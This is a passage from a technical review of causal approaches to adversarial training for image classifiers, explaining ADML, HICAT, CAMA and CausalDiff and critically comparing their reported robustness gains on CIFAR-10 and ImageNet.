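The team that developed CAFE, at the South Korean university KAIST, also adapted double machine learning, another tool from economics. In *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, Lee, Kim and Ro (2023) noticed that some classes are much easier to attack than others, whichever network or form of adversarial training they used. They wanted to measure this vulnerability as a causal effect and then reduce it.

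Double machine learning estimates the effect θ of a treatment t on an outcome y when other known variables x influence both. In its simplest form, it assumes that

y = f(x) + θ · t + u and t = g(x) + v,

where u and v are the parts that x doesn't explain. Suppose doctors choose the dose of a drug partly according to a patient's medical history. One model predicts the usual dose for that history, and another predicts the usual blood pressure. If a patient received 10 milligrams more than predicted and had a blood pressure 5 points lower than predicted, this suggests an effect of −0.5 points per milligram. To avoid bias, researchers fit the two models on one part of the data, estimate the effect on another part, and then swap the parts.

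In Lee and colleagues' version, called ADML, x is the natural image, t is a perturbation that fools the network, and y is the prediction. The effect θ is then a measure of how strongly the network responds to the perturbation. Reducing it directly would require second-order gradients, which are expensive, so they use an approximation. In the end, each training step works like this:

1. Attack a batch of images with projected gradient descent and split the batch in half.
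2. Compute the loss of an existing defence, such as TRADES, on the first half.
3. In the second half, keep only the images on which the attack succeeded.
4. For each of these, add τ · L(x + t, y) + L(x, y), where τ = 1/p − 1 and p is the probability that the network gives to its wrong answer.
5. Adjust the network to lower the total.

If the network gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.4, τ is 1.5, but at a probability of 0.9, τ is only 0.11. Training therefore gives the most weight to images that the network gets narrowly wrong and very little to those it gets confidently wrong.

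This method is a reweighted form of adversarial training, and the causal theory supports it only loosely. It trains the same network on both halves of the batch, so the second half isn't held out as double machine learning requires. It also doesn't need to infer the network's sensitivity from observational data, as one must with patients, because the network is a known function and its gradient gives the effect of any small change in the image.

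The reported gains from adversarial double machine learning (ADML) are large. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, by 3.2 to 8.6 points across four convolutional networks and four existing defences. With a ResNet-18, adding ADML to plain adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 49.5% to 55.6% and clean accuracy from 83.1% to 84.5%. The gains on vision transformers were less consistent, and in one case robust accuracy fell slightly.

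Lee and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the batch wasn't split, the ResNet-18 had 51.0% robust accuracy. When the batch was split but failed attacks were included along with successful ones, it had 49.2%, no better than plain adversarial training. So the choice of images matters a great deal. These tests don't show what the weight τ contributes. Testing that would require keeping the same images and weighting them equally.

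Part of ADML's apparent robustness disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than projected gradient descent, which gives some reason for caution. ADML raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.9 points under 30 steps of projected gradient descent but by 6.1 under AutoAttack. For VGG-16, an older design, the gains were 13.6 and 8.2 points. The main experiments use only standard attacks, and an attack designed for ADML might find more errors.

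### HICAT and helpful backgrounds

CausalAdv and CiiV treat features that don't cause the label as harmful. Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) that context can also help. They removed the backgrounds from 50 ImageNet photographs per class and measured the change in accuracy. Some classes became much harder to recognise, while others were unaffected or became easier. A defence that suppresses every background would therefore discard useful information.

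Their method, HICAT, has a simpler causal model than the others. The object in the foreground causes the label, and the background may support the right answer or mislead the network. The method builds on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the correct class. Some earlier defences train the network to give an attacked image the same prediction as its inverse example. Luo and colleagues found that the extra confidence often comes from the background, so they correct the target before using it:

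corrected scores = scores for the inverse example − w · scores for its background alone.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and should be near 1 when the background is misleading. To set it, the method replaces the object in each photograph with noise and measures how the confidence of a separate classifier changes. If confidence in the correct class falls, the background counts as helpful or neutral and w is near 0. If it rises, the background counts as misleading and w is near 1. A small network learns to predict this result, so the measurement doesn't have to be repeated throughout training. A further loss term pushes the scores for the whole image away from those for the background.

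This measurement doesn't quite test whether the background helps the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.6 for a cow on a beach, and 0.01 after noise replaces the cow. Because confidence fell, the method counts the beach as helpful or neutral, even though the cow might well have scored 0.9 in a meadow. Removing the object mainly shows how much the object matters. Measuring the background's effect would require removing or replacing the background, as Luo and colleagues did in their study of ImageNet classes.

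On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, HICAT reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for the same team's earlier method, DHAT, which always subtracts the full background score. Clean accuracy rose from 83.95% to 85.92%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 41.70% to 42.85%. Luo and colleagues also tested the adaptive weights separately on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 52.99% with fixed weights, 53.73% with one weight per class, and 54.56% with one per image. Using a separate weight for each image therefore adds about 1.6 points over fixed weights, even if the weight measures something other than how helpful the background is.

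### Predicting with a causal model

A classifier can learn how a class and other hidden factors produce an image, then pick the class that best explains the image it receives. Analysis by synthesis does this for digits, whereas the defences described so far use a network that maps an image directly to class scores.

Zhang, Zhang and Li took such an approach in 2020 with a method called CAMA. According to the CausalAdv paper by Zhang and colleagues, one of whom co-invented CAMA, the method gives the perturbation its own place in the causal model and treats an altered image as the result of setting a hidden variable to a new value. CAMA aims to handle kinds of perturbation absent from training, a broader goal than resisting a worst-case attack within a fixed budget. For example, a model that has learned that digits can shift sideways can represent a shifted 7 as a 7 plus a shift.

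CausalDiff, from 2024, applies a similar idea to diffusion models. It is designed to separate the hidden factors that cause the label from those that don't, and it classifies the image using only the first group. Before this, it uses the diffusion model to clean the image, a step called purification.

Both the cleaning and the search for hidden factors make these classifiers hard to test fairly. They can involve many steps and random noise, so a standard attack may fail because its gradients are useless. RobustBench generally excludes such classifiers for this reason. A high AutoAttack score would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness for them than for CausalAdv or HICAT.

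### Comparing the gains

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each method's developers trained both networks in its row and ran the attacks.

| Method | Network | Added to or compared with | Robust accuracy without it | Robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | WideResNet-34-10 | Plain adversarial training | 49.58% | 51.56% |
| CausalAdv | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.46% | 54.09% |
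| CAFE | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| CAFE | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 46.1% | 46.7% |
| CiiV | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 43.18% | 54.21% |
| ADML | ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| ADML | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 50.7% | 55.9% |
| HICAT | WideResNet-28-10 | DHAT | 53.10% | 54.56% |

The baselines differ almost as much as the methods do. CAFE and ADML come from the same three researchers in the same year, yet a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training scores 43.0% in the CAFE paper and 49.5% in the ADML paper. This 6.5-point gap is larger than any gain CAFE achieved on CIFAR-10. The best ResNet-18 with CAFE, at 48.5%, is less robust than the ADML paper's baseline.

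Ordinary training choices could account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues used a higher learning rate and stopped training early to prevent overfitting. In the CausalAdv experiments, using the model from the best point in training instead of the last added 5.5 points under projected gradient descent. A causal term that adds 2 points to a poorly tuned baseline may therefore add nothing to a well-tuned one. It is also unclear which method is best, because the papers' main comparisons leave out other teams' causal defences.

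Adding training images raises robust accuracy more than most of these terms do. When Luo and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to CIFAR-10, DHAT's robust accuracy rose by 3.8 points, whereas replacing DHAT with HICAT had added 1.5. Increasing the number of synthetic images from 5,000 to 200,000 raised HICAT's robust accuracy from 55.38% to 61.32%. The two gains can be combined, since HICAT was still 1.2 points ahead of DHAT when both used 50,000 synthetic images. But the top entry on RobustBench, with 73.71%, uses TRADES, a large network and many synthetic images, and has no causal term.

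ADML is an exception, if its results hold up. Combined with an existing defence that also perturbs the network's weights during training, it gave a ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 59.7% without extra images. RobustBench lists 58.50% for a close variant of that network trained with 100 million synthetic images. ADML also raised the robust accuracy of a larger network, already trained on synthetic images, from 64.0% to 70.5%. Such large gains from a short extra phase of reweighted training would be valuable whether or not the causal argument is right. They also make it more important for independent researchers to test the trained networks with several attack losses and many random starting points.
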